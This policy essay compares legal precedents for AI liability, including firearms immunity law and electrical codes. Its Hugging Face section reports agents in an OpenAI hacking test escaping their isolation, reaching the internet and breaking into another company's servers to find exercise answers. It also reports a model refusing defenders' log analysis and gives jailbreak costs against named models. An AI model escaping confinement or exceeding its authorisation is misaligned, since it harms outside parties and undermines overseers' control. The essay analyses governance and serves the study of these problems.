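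Modifying a model is much cheaper than building one. As Wang and colleagues explain, people can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer made it, and without the developer's knowledge. Failure First's *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* found that every version of Llama in its collection fine-tuned by outsiders had lost the original's safety behaviour.

Wang and colleagues think that this also makes the rule for component makers harder to apply. A motor remains a separate part inside a blender, but nobody can divide a fine-tuned model into the developer's part and the customer's part. A court would have to work out what each changed and how the change led to the harm, which would make litigation longer and more expensive. They may overstate the difficulty, because the original weights usually survive and an expert could give the original and fine-tuned models the same requests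 and compare the answers.

A hosted model leaves its provider with far more control than a motor maker has. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are among the best-known critics of attempts to make models themselves safe, but in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) they accept that providers of closed models can monitor requests and identify malicious users afterwards. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, perhaps alongside evidence of an actual attack, while the model has to judge each request as it arrives. The risk of suspension or prosecution may also deter malicious users. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also complained that developers had published very little about how well their monitoring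 worked.

Whether a precedent applies also depends on the number of producers. Wang and colleagues estimate that training a large general-purpose model takes roughly 100 times as much computation as training earlier systems did. As a result, a few providers supply many businesses. Inspecting those providers is easier than inspecting all their customers, but it helps only if customers can't easily switch to a provider that inspectors can't reach.

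### Can anyone judge danger from the model alone?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an approaching deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model isn't given, and the text could be an ordinary message from a colleague. A model would therefore have to refuse to write all emails to reliably avoid writing phishing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences belong mainly where attackers use the output, for instance in email scanners. Ng relied on the same idea when he asked regulators to assess applications.

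AI as Normal Technology allows a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. The essay originally also listed sexual images of adults made without their consent, but Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still thought it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because legitimate users would lose fairly little.

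That correction suggests a better test than the essay's title does, which is how much legitimate use a developer would lose by refusing a whole category of requests. A developer can apply this test even though a model rarely knows what a user intends. Refusing to help with any emails would ruin the product, while refusing to give detailed instructions for making a nerve agent would inconvenience very few people. Refusing general questions about growing cells is closer to refusing emails, because biology students ask them all the time.

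A lack of context also makes models refuse legitimate requests. After a break-in in July 2026, engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, needed to read more than 17,000 of the attacker's logs. The American model they tried first refused to process them, according to Alex Goryachev, so they used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The first model's safeguards could not distinguish the defenders from a hacker, and a hacker could have switched to GLM 5.2 just as easily.

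Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard part of making a biological weapon was the laboratory work. By December 2025, however, AISI had found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, so models may help with the hard part too. That makes misuse more dangerous, but it doesn't make it easier for a model to distinguish a terrorist's question from a student's.

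In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it, and he objected to blanket statements that rule out either kind. He is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than the papers' titles suggest, because they say that testing models and training them to refuse harmful requests are not useless. But O'Keefe's qualified claim matters for legislation, because a statute can require precautions against a few listed harms without assuming that anyone can certify a model as safe for everything.

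Wang and colleagues are more sceptical about regulating models. They point out that a model's many uses have little in common except technical properties such as size and training computation, so model-level rules end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They criticise SB 1047 for requiring developers to assess harm before anyone had put the model to use. They also warn that rules about a technique encourage people to get the same result with a different technique. In their example, the European Union regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, and seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations that may be no safer.

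They still accept technical rules if rules about uses are impractical for the risk in question; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of regulating outweigh the harms. SB 1047 meets these conditions better than their criticism of it implies, since it covered only catastrophes, and they agree that waiting for a catastrophe may be too late. The case for such a rule depends largely on how plausible the catastrophe is. Wang and colleagues observe that a would-be bioterrorist still needs materials and a laboratory, and that AI probably doesn't remove those barriers. If so, guarding the materials may do more good than restricting the model.

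McDermid and colleagues suggest dividing the work between national AI regulators and the existing regulators of each sector. The same humanoid robot needs limits on its strength in a care home and a reliable off switch for maintenance staff in a factory, so only someone who knows the setting can assess it. But a shipping regulator has neither the legal powers nor the staff to deal with dangers outside shipping. They borrow the term "particular risks" from safety engineering, where the standard example is an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. National AI regulators would handle risks of this kind, such as a fault that disables the booking systems for every form of transport at once, and existing regulators would handle narrower problems. This seems the most sensible position in the dispute, because most harms depend on the setting and the exceptions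 are mainly the large ones that SB 1047 was about.

### How safeguards held up in 2026

A model-level rule achieves little if attackers can easily defeat the precautions it requires. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak" for each of four hosted models. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking. A technique that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area tested cost $58, and a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost of finding one above $14,000. It cautioned that its figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and that a skilled attacker would find more ways around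 the safeguards.

Other tests of the two strongest models were less encouraging. Nicola Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tried 7,826 harmful requests on two Anthropic models, one of them Fable 5, and concluded that even the best models "remain reliably breakable" under sustained automated attack. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, because Franco counted individual successes while FAR.AI was looking for a reusable technique. Human experts do better than automated attacks. AISI's testers found a technique that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI gave them for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. For GPT-5.6, they found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic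 Cyber Risk*. OpenAI says it dealt with the specific attacks they reported.

Traditional safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million operations or fewer, as McDermid and colleagues note, and no model's safeguards are close to that. A law that demanded a guarantee would therefore ban every capable model. A duty of reasonable care is more practical, because the gap between $58 and $14,000 shows that developers can do much better or worse. FAR.AI says that a known defence exists for every weakness it found, which is useful evidence for a victim who has to prove that a safer design was available.

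### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face began as a test at OpenAI. To measure how well several models could hack, OpenAI reduced their safeguards and set them exercises on isolated virtual computers. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI ran many copies as agents, which carry out a task by running code and deciding the next step themselves. It meant the copies to work offline and separately.

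According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in the company's own infrastructure, used them to exchange messages and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the exercises. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. One agent, in its written reasoning, described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. Most of the agents already had the correct answers, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

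The research organisation METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose models were behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company announced its involvement two days later. One of its teams had already noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. METR's investigation has limits because OpenAI requested it and asked METR and its partner, Redwood Research, to examine only July 7 to 13 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

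*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during similar tests.

### When no user directed the harm

The hammer argument assumes that every misuse has a person behind it whom the law can punish. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But the company was the user as well as the developer, so a rule on downstream use could have applied to it if the rule required care and not just the absence of bad intent.

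Computer crime law mostly depends on intent. Britain's Computer Misuse Act does not expressly cover an attack by an AI agent that its operator neither intended nor knew about, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). The Act mentions recklessness only in relation to the harm that a deliberate act might cause. Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, sees a possible gap in the law over whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be an offence, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. Cohen and colleagues raise a similar question about the main American hacking statute. HSF Kramer suggests that civil claims may be simpler, because an agent is not a legal person and liability has to fall on the people or organisations around it. No court has had to decide the matter between OpenAI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face's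 chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that the company would not sue for the time being but called for a change in American law, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*.

An ordinary customer would be a harder case for a rule that binds only users. Suppose an accounting firm asks a hosted agent to match invoices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computer to get a missing one. The firm didn't ask for this and may have had no reason to expect it. Fining the firm might make it more careful about which agents it uses, but only the provider can retrain the model.

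The provider can also change the software around the model. CyberScoop reported that in later tests, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure "can drop over 100x" when a model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends on more than the model. But the provider controlled the context that mattered here, whereas it doesn't control the attachment to a phishing email. In *The five-day gap*, an article for law firms, Neil Cameron argues that the "relevant unit of governance" is the whole system through which a model can act, not the model. For harm by agents, that system would also be a better target for legislation than the model or the user.

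Upstream rules can miss such incidents too. A duty that begins when a developer releases a model would not have applied to a prototype, and California's SB 53 did not cover the incident. In *AI Governance*, Cahoon and Sparacino (2026) report that David Hoffman, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Duke University, blames a failure of governance, not "rogue AI", and wants outside oversight of testing. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Kate Klonick (2026) also rejects the "rogue AI" explanation and warns that self-serving hype is leading regulators to the wrong fixes. If Hoffman and Klonick are right that people were at fault, the case for regulating developers is stronger, because those people worked for one.

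### Questions to ask of a precedent

These features raise questions about any older regime that people cite in the AI dispute, and the answers will often differ between hosted and open-weight models.

1. Does the rule rely on a use that the maker declares?
2. Can tests of the product on its own reveal the danger before anyone uses it?
3. Can the maker still monitor, correct or withdraw the product after supplying it?
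4. Can other people cheaply remove the maker's precautions, and who is responsible if they do?
5. Does the rule work only if some person intended the harm?
6. Are there few enough suppliers to supervise, and can a buyer whom one refuses go to another outside the law's reach?
7. How much harm can a single product do before anyone can stop it?

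## Immunity for firearms makers

Product liability seldom helps the victim of a shooting, because the gun has usually worked as its maker designed it. In the late 1990s, American cities tried other legal arguments to make the gun industry pay for crime. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which protects gun companies from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The act is the closest precedent for a law that would protect AI developers from liability when someone misuses a model that works as designed.

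### The city lawsuits

New Orleans and Chicago sued gun companies in late 1998, and about 30 other cities and counties followed. New Orleans argued that guns were defective because they lacked locks and other devices to stop children and thieves from firing them. Chicago sued under public nuisance law, which prohibits unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as public safety. It accused the industry of supplying suburban shops with more guns than lawful buyers wanted, knowing that many would end up in the city.

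Courts disagreed about these claims. The Ohio Supreme Court let Cincinnati's suit go ahead in 2002, while the Illinois Supreme Court threw out Chicago's in 2004. A suit could also change a company's behaviour without a verdict. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed with the Clinton administration and several cities to fit locks, develop guns that only their owners could fire, and hold its dealers to a code of conduct. Gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson, and most of the agreement lapsed after the company was sold in 2001.

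### What the Act bars and allows

The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), bars civil suits against makers, sellers and their trade associations over harm from the "criminal or unlawful misuse" of guns, ammunition or their components. It covers suits by governments and private plaintiffs in both state and federal courts, and it required courts to dismiss suits that were pending when it took effect. Gun makers, importers and dealers are protected only if they hold a federal licence.

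Six kinds of case can still go ahead:

- a victim's suit against someone convicted of supplying a gun knowing that the recipient would use it in a violent or drug crime;
- a suit against a seller for negligent entrustment, or for negligence that consists of breaking a safety law;
- a suit over a knowing violation of a law "applicable to the sale or marketing of the product", if the violation was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm;
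- a claim for breach of contract or warranty;
- a claim for injury from a defect in design or manufacture;
- enforcement of federal gun laws by the US attorney general.

The exception for defects doesn't apply if someone fires the gun in a deliberate act that is also a crime, because the Act treats that act as the only cause of the injury. In *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), a 13-year-old took the magazine out of his father's pistol, thought this had unloaded it, and shot and killed a friend. The friend's parents argued that the pistol should have had a device to prevent this. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected the claim because pulling the trigger was a crime, even though the boy had not expected the gun to fire. The Act can therefore protect the maker of an arguably defective gun, which goes further than the rule for hammers and motors.

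Most of the important litigation has been about the third exception. Lawyers call it the predicate exception, because the plaintiff must first show that the company violated another law, the "predicate statute". The Act doesn't say whether that law has to be about guns.

### Sandy Hook and the marketing claim

In December 2012, Adam Lanza killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. He used a Bushmaster XM15-E2S, a semi-automatic rifle that his mother had bought legally. Victims' families sued the distributor, the shop, and Remington, which owned the Bushmaster brand.

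The families first claimed negligent entrustment, arguing that a company should expect civilians to misuse a rifle designed for soldiers. The courts rejected the claim because this argument would have applied to every civilian buyer, and the sellers had no particular reason to think Lanza's mother was dangerous.

The marketing claim was more successful. Connecticut's Unfair Trade Practices Act prohibits unfair conduct in any kind of business. The families' complaint, as quoted by the law firm McGuireWoods, alleged that Remington had broken the act by promoting the rifle's "suitability for offensive combat missions". The defendants replied that a general consumer law was not "applicable" to gun sales in the sense Congress meant. Some courts had already read the exception to cover laws that regulate firearms but not "general tort theories that happened to have been codified" (quoted in Day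 Pitney, 2019).

In March 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court voted four to three to let the families' marketing claim continue, but dismissed most of their case, according to Justia's *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC*. The majority used the dictionary meaning of "applicable", "capable of being applied". NSSF (2019), the industry's trade association, praised the dissent and said the majority had read a limited exception too broadly.

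Plaintiffs who get past this stage can demand a company's internal documents. A blog essay for the Harvard Law Review (2019) gives this as the reason gun makers had "fought hard to limit exceptions". The US Supreme Court declined to hear Remington's appeal. The company went bankrupt, and in February 2022 its insurers settled for $73 million. No court decided whether the advertisements were unlawful or had influenced Lanza, so the case is evidence only of what the exception allows plaintiffs to argue. Connecticut judges still use the broad reading. A *Memorandum of Decision Denying Motions to Strike* (November 2025) applied the exception to claims about allegedly false representations.

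### Mexico's suit, and the difference between knowing and aiding

Mexico sued seven American gun makers and a distributor in 2021, alleging that they had helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers working for drug cartels. Aiding an illegal sale is one of the violations the predicate exception lists. A federal trial court dismissed the suit, but an appeals court revived part of it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* recounts.

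The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes at length from Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, which explains when a supplier becomes an accomplice. The supplier has to take part in the crime and want it to succeed. Selling goods on the open market is not enough, even if the supplier knows that some customers will misuse them. Failing to prevent a crime is rarely enough either, unless the supplier has an "independent duty to act".

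Kagan compared two earlier cases. In *Direct Sales* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold morphine to a small-town doctor who was supplying it illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but this doctor bought at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, about 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, although federal officials had warned it that criminal doctors were buying from it. The Court held that the pharmacy could be convicted.

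In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of a terrorist attack sued social media companies that knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms. The Supreme Court held that the companies had not aided the attack, because they had only failed to remove the accounts and had given ISIS no special treatment.

Mexico's evidence was more like the evidence against Twitter. The gun makers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and the makers offered no special terms to the criminal dealers. Mexico had not named those dealers or given good reason to think the makers knew who they were. It also complained about military-style rifles and guns with Spanish names, but Kagan pointed out that these are widely legal and appeal to many lawful buyers. The makers could have used serial numbers that are harder to remove, but this didn't help Mexico's case either, because federal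 law doesn't require them.

The Court did not decide whether the makers had been careless. Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting because the Act does not let plaintiffs win by showing negligence alone, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes. The decision therefore does not show that ordinary law excuses careless suppliers. The ruling also left limits on the immunity, according to both Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* and a commentary on the conservative Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* page. Everytown Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, tells other lawyers that they "can and do win" against the industry.

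By Kagan's test, an AI company that merely knows some customers will use its model for crime is not an accomplice. It would probably become one if it noticed that an account was attacking hospitals and offered that customer a discount and technical help. The answer is less clear if the company identifies the attacker and keeps serving the account on ordinary terms. Kagan doubted that such conduct would be aiding and abetting, but did not settle the matter. This situation could arise often with hosted models, whose providers deal directly with users, while a developer of open-weight models knows less about its users than a gun maker knows about its dealers.

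A rule that depends on knowledge can also reward a provider for not looking for misuse. A legislature can correct this by requiring providers to monitor for it, which would give them the "independent duty to act" that the gun makers lacked.

### State laws written to fit the exception

After the Connecticut ruling, several states passed laws specifically about the gun industry, so that plaintiffs would have a predicate statute even under the narrow reading. New York's 2021 law requires gun companies to use reasonable controls to prevent the unlawful sale, possession and use of their products in the state. The attorney general, cities and injured people can sue over violations. New Jersey, California, Illinois and others have similar laws.

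The industry argues that these laws revive the suits Congress meant to end. The argument has some merit, because New York's duty resembles what the cities had asked courts to impose. But Congress wrote an exception for state statutes, and New York used it. The federal appeals court for New York rejected a challenge to the whole law in July 2025. In 2023, another appeals court had dismissed a challenge to New Jersey's law as premature because the state had not yet enforced it. A plaintiff still has to show that a company knowingly violated the law, which may be difficult when the law only requires the company to act reasonably.

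Congress could close this route. The *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (Office of Senator Curtis, 2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, would rewrite the existing Act's definitions in a section whose stated purpose is to "halt the spread of frivolous lawsuits". It would also require courts to dismiss barred suits already under way.

### The upstream rules beside the immunity

Congress found in the Act that federal, state and local laws already "heavily regulated" guns. Federal law requires makers and dealers to have licences, makers to put serial numbers on guns, and licensed dealers to keep records and run background checks on buyers. It has also required owners to register machine guns since 1934, and has barred civilians from buying newly made ones since 1986. An inspector can identify a machine gun without knowing what its owner intends to do with it, because it fires more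 than once for each pull of the trigger. A compute threshold for AI models is also easy to check, but compute indicates danger much less directly than automatic fire does.

*Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) extended upstream control to unfinished products. Companies had been selling kits for making "ghost guns", which are working guns without serial numbers. Many sold the kits without background checks, on the theory that a kit was not yet a gun. A 2022 federal rule applied the ordinary requirements for guns to kits that buyers could readily complete. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 because the Gun Control Act of 1968 covers weapons that someone can readily convert to fire, but it did not decide that every kit qualifies.

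This is a useful precedent for open-weight models because it shows that a law can regulate a product before the buyer takes the last easy step that makes it dangerous. But a gun kit has only one obvious use, while a model that becomes dangerous after cheap fine-tuning may have thousands of good uses without that fine-tuning. Treating the model as a weapon would therefore prevent far more good uses.

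Most federal gun rules concern who may make, sell or own a gun, and few concern its safety. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of household products such as toasters, but Congress has denied it authority over guns. Lawsuits were therefore one of the few ways to press for safer designs nationwide, and the Act removed much of that pressure.

Few studies have directly examined whether immunity made guns less safe. The Act took effect nationwide at once, and many states had already restricted suits against gun makers, so researchers have no obvious comparison group. Smith & Wesson's 2000 agreement suggests that the threat of liability could lead to design changes, but the boycott that followed suggests that customers might have resisted them.

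### What Congress's decision shows

Congress declared in the Act that businesses "are not, and should not, be liable" when criminals misuse guns that work as designed. It called the cities' legal theories "without foundation in hundreds of years of the common law". Noel Francisco, who argued the Mexico case for Smith & Wesson, told the ABA Journal that "we are not legally responsible for criminals misusing that product". Opponents of SB 1047 could argue that Congress considered whether makers of one of the most dangerous consumer products should be liable for its misuse, and decided they should not.

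Under ordinary law, it was uncertain whether the cities' claims would succeed. Congress worried that a "maverick" judge or a jury might accept them, and the Ohio court had already accepted that Cincinnati might have a case, but the Illinois court's decision suggests that many such suits would have failed. Supporters of developer liability can reply that nobody needs immunity from suits that are bound to fail. This is only partly convincing, because a company can also want immunity from hopeless suits, which are expensive to defend.

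Some of the reasons for the Act don't apply to AI. Its first two findings are about the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms, and there is no comparable right to own a language model, although developers might invoke free speech. The possible harm also differs in scale.

Congress also objected that the cities were using courts to "circumvent the Legislative branch". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson relied on this objection in a separate opinion in the Mexico case, writing that the Act preserves the power of the political branches, "both state and federal", to decide the industry's duties. On her reading, the Act is a good argument against letting judges invent duties for AI developers, but not against legislation such as SB 1047, which would have set those duties by statute.

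### Proposed shields for AI developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. It would protect developers from liability for AI errors when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses the AI to serve a client. Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful conduct with their models. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, compares that idea to the firearms Act and Section 230.

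| | What the shield covers | What it asks in return | What it leaves open to suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms Act (2005) | Criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun | A federal licence for gun makers and dealers | The six exceptions |
| RISE Act (2025) | Errors in a licensed professional's work for a client | Published model card, model specification and known limitations, with updates within 30 days | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, and harm caused by a late update |
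| Illinois SB 3444 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | Published safety protocol and transparency report | Intentional or reckless harm |
| White House framework (2026) | State penalties for a third party's unlawful conduct | Nothing specific | General state laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety |

The RISE Act asks for the most disclosure. To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to disclose a model card, which describes the model's training data, tests, intended uses and limitations, and a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers. The developer could leave out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason for each omission. If a doctor relied on an AI tool that gave the wrong dose, the patient could still sue the doctor, who is supposed to check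 the answer, but not a developer that had met the conditions.

The RISE Act resembles the component rule because a responsible professional stands between the developer and the victim. It is nearly the reverse of the firearms Act, which mainly protects makers whose products work. It would protect developers whose products fail, even where a reasonable developer could have foreseen that the error would cause harm. Senator Lummis denied that it was "blanket immunity" in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). The bill has attracted little support, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors and no action since its introduction.

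SB 3444 covered many of the same catastrophes as SB 1047, but it would have shielded developers from liability for them. These included harm from a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The firearms Act has no equivalent, because it covers harm caused by a person misusing a gun. Developers would have written their own safety protocols, and the bill required them to follow those protocols only before release. A developer that was careless but not reckless would have owed no damages for a disaster.

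Two law professors criticised this exchange in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Fortune's report on the bill. Anat Lior said the bill set the bar "very low", since the law usually ignores a company's state of mind when the activity is highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil objected that developers would get "near total protection" in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Their criticism seems right, because the bill would have weakened the incentive to take care where the possible harm was greatest.

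OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. But in May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the law with annual audits, which both companies had endorsed.

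The White House proposal is the closest to the firearms Act in what it covers, but it would not come with comparable upstream rules. The same document recommends that states not regulate AI development and that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI. The proposal's ban on "penalising" developers might stop only fines, or it might also stop victims' claims for compensation, and Alston & Bird found its intended reach unclear.

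Other proposals in Congress would increase liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill covers developer and deployer liability in separate sections, and Nelson Mullins (2026) notes that it conflicts with the White House framework on this point. After the Hugging Face incident, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and plan to include company liability in their AI legislation when they take control in January (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and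 Liability*).

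## Electricity: utilities, wiring codes and certified appliances

Within a few decades of the first commercial electric lighting, American insurers, cities and states were regulating almost every step between the power station and the lamp. They wanted to prevent fires and electrocutions, and their rules hardly ever depended on what a customer wanted the power for. Electricity is therefore a weaker precedent than it seems for people who want AI law to leave models alone. It appeals to them because it has at least as many uses as a language model, and nobody expects a power company to answer for what its customers do with the current.

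### Fires, deaths and the first rules

In May 1881, Thomas Edison assured the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of that year, according to the textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*. The insurers published a standard for wires and lamps in October. One of its five rules was that wires must be able to carry 50% more current than the connected load.

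Overhead electrical wires killed people in the streets. In 1889 a lineman died in a tangle of wires above a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan that included several city aldermen. New York made companies bury their high-voltage lines. Some companies fought the city in court, and for a short time most of the city's electrical system was off. Clarke and Cooke (2022) give this account in *The ‘Old AI’*. They warn that they are not historians and have probably made an important mistake somewhere, but the New York episode is well documented elsewhere.

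Edison opposed burying the wires and wanted instead to prohibit alternating current, which his competitors sold and he did not. Clarke and Cooke consider neither kind of current inherently more dangerous, so a ban would have done more to eliminate his competition than to make electricity safer.

### Who could refuse what to whom

A company that wanted to run wires along a city's streets needed the city's permission, called a franchise, and the city could attach conditions. States took over much of this regulation from 1907, when New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions broad powers over utilities. A commission typically protects a utility from competition, and in return the utility must get its prices approved and serve everyone in its territory on equal terms. The utility can cut off a customer who doesn't pay or whose wiring is dangerous, but it can't turn away a lawful business because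 it dislikes it.

Rules for wiring inside buildings came from insurers. By 1895 the United States had five conflicting codes. In March 1896, engineers, insurers, and telegraph and street railway companies met in New York to agree on a single code, according to the minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, *Joint Conference of Electrical, Insurance and Allied Interests*. They sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, and the National Electrical Code appeared in 1897. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, has published it since 1911.

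The insurers also backed a laboratory, which began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau (Weil, 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*) and became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. In 1898 it published a list of approved fittings. In the 1899 edition of its *National Electrical Code*, the National Board of Fire Underwriters told wiremen that "only approved fittings should be used". Owners paid less for fire insurance if their buildings met the code and contained approved products. They therefore wanted approved switches, wiremen bought them, and manufacturers without UL's approval lost sales, although no law yet required that approval.

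The code is still a private document, and it binds people only when a state or city adopts it. In Washington State, for example, *Electricians and Electrical Installations* (Washington State Legislature, 2023) requires wiring to follow approved methods. Following the code is prima facie evidence of this, which means it is enough unless someone proves otherwise. Materials must conform to the applicable standards or be acceptable to an accredited testing laboratory. For hot tubs and swimming pools, the state also bans the sale of electrical equipment without a laboratory's mark. Electrical contractors need a licence and a $4,000 bond, which can pay for damage from faulty work.

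| Who decides | What they can refuse | To whom | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| City or state commission | A franchise or a price rise | Utility | Poor terms for the public |
| Fire insurer | Cover, or a lower premium | Building owner | Unsafe wiring or unapproved fittings |
| Testing laboratory | Its mark | Manufacturer | A sample fails a published test |
| Licensing department | A licence | Electrical contractor | No bond or no qualified supervisor |
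| Inspector | Approval of the work | Owner or contractor | The installation breaks the code |
| Utility | Current | Customer | No approval, or unpaid bills |

An inspector's refusal is powerful because a building is nearly useless without electricity and its owner usually has only one utility to ask. Washington law also limits the inspector's power to delay. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.28.101*, if an inspector misses a 24-hour deadline after a written request, the utility may connect the building as long as it displays a work permit.

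Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Electrical Currents* (2025) reports 313,794 inspections in the year to June 2025 and 62,775 written corrections, 53% of them for serious safety concerns. These figures show that licensed electricians still make mistakes, but they don't measure how many fires the inspectors prevented.

States use different editions of the National Electrical Code. In September 2026, 19 states had adopted the 2023 edition in some form and six were already on the 2026 edition, according to *Wisconsin Adopts 2023 National Electrical Code* (Morris, 2026). Wisconsin had just moved up from the 2017 edition. Adopting the code also has little effect without inspectors to enforce it. *Adoption of the National Electrical Code by State or Local Jurisdiction*, an older survey by the electrical manufacturers' association NEMA, found three inspectors for all of Alaska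 outside Anchorage, Fairbanks and Juneau.

### One device and its effect on deaths

The most common correction in Washington was for a missing ground-fault circuit interrupter, or GFCI, in a home. A GFCI protects people from currents that are far too small to blow a fuse but can still kill. It compares the current flowing out to an appliance with the current coming back, because any difference may be passing through a person to the ground. It cuts the power when the difference exceeds about 4 to 6 thousandths of an ampere, according to *Protect You From Electrical Shock Hazards*, a guide from Congress's workplace rights office (OCWR).

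The code required GFCIs for outdoor sockets from 1971, bathrooms from 1975, garages from 1978 and sockets near kitchen sinks from 1987. It mostly applies to new buildings and major renovations, so the devices spread slowly. The Electrical Safety Foundation International, a nonprofit that promotes them, estimates that 21 million homes had them in 1980 and 75 million in 2020.

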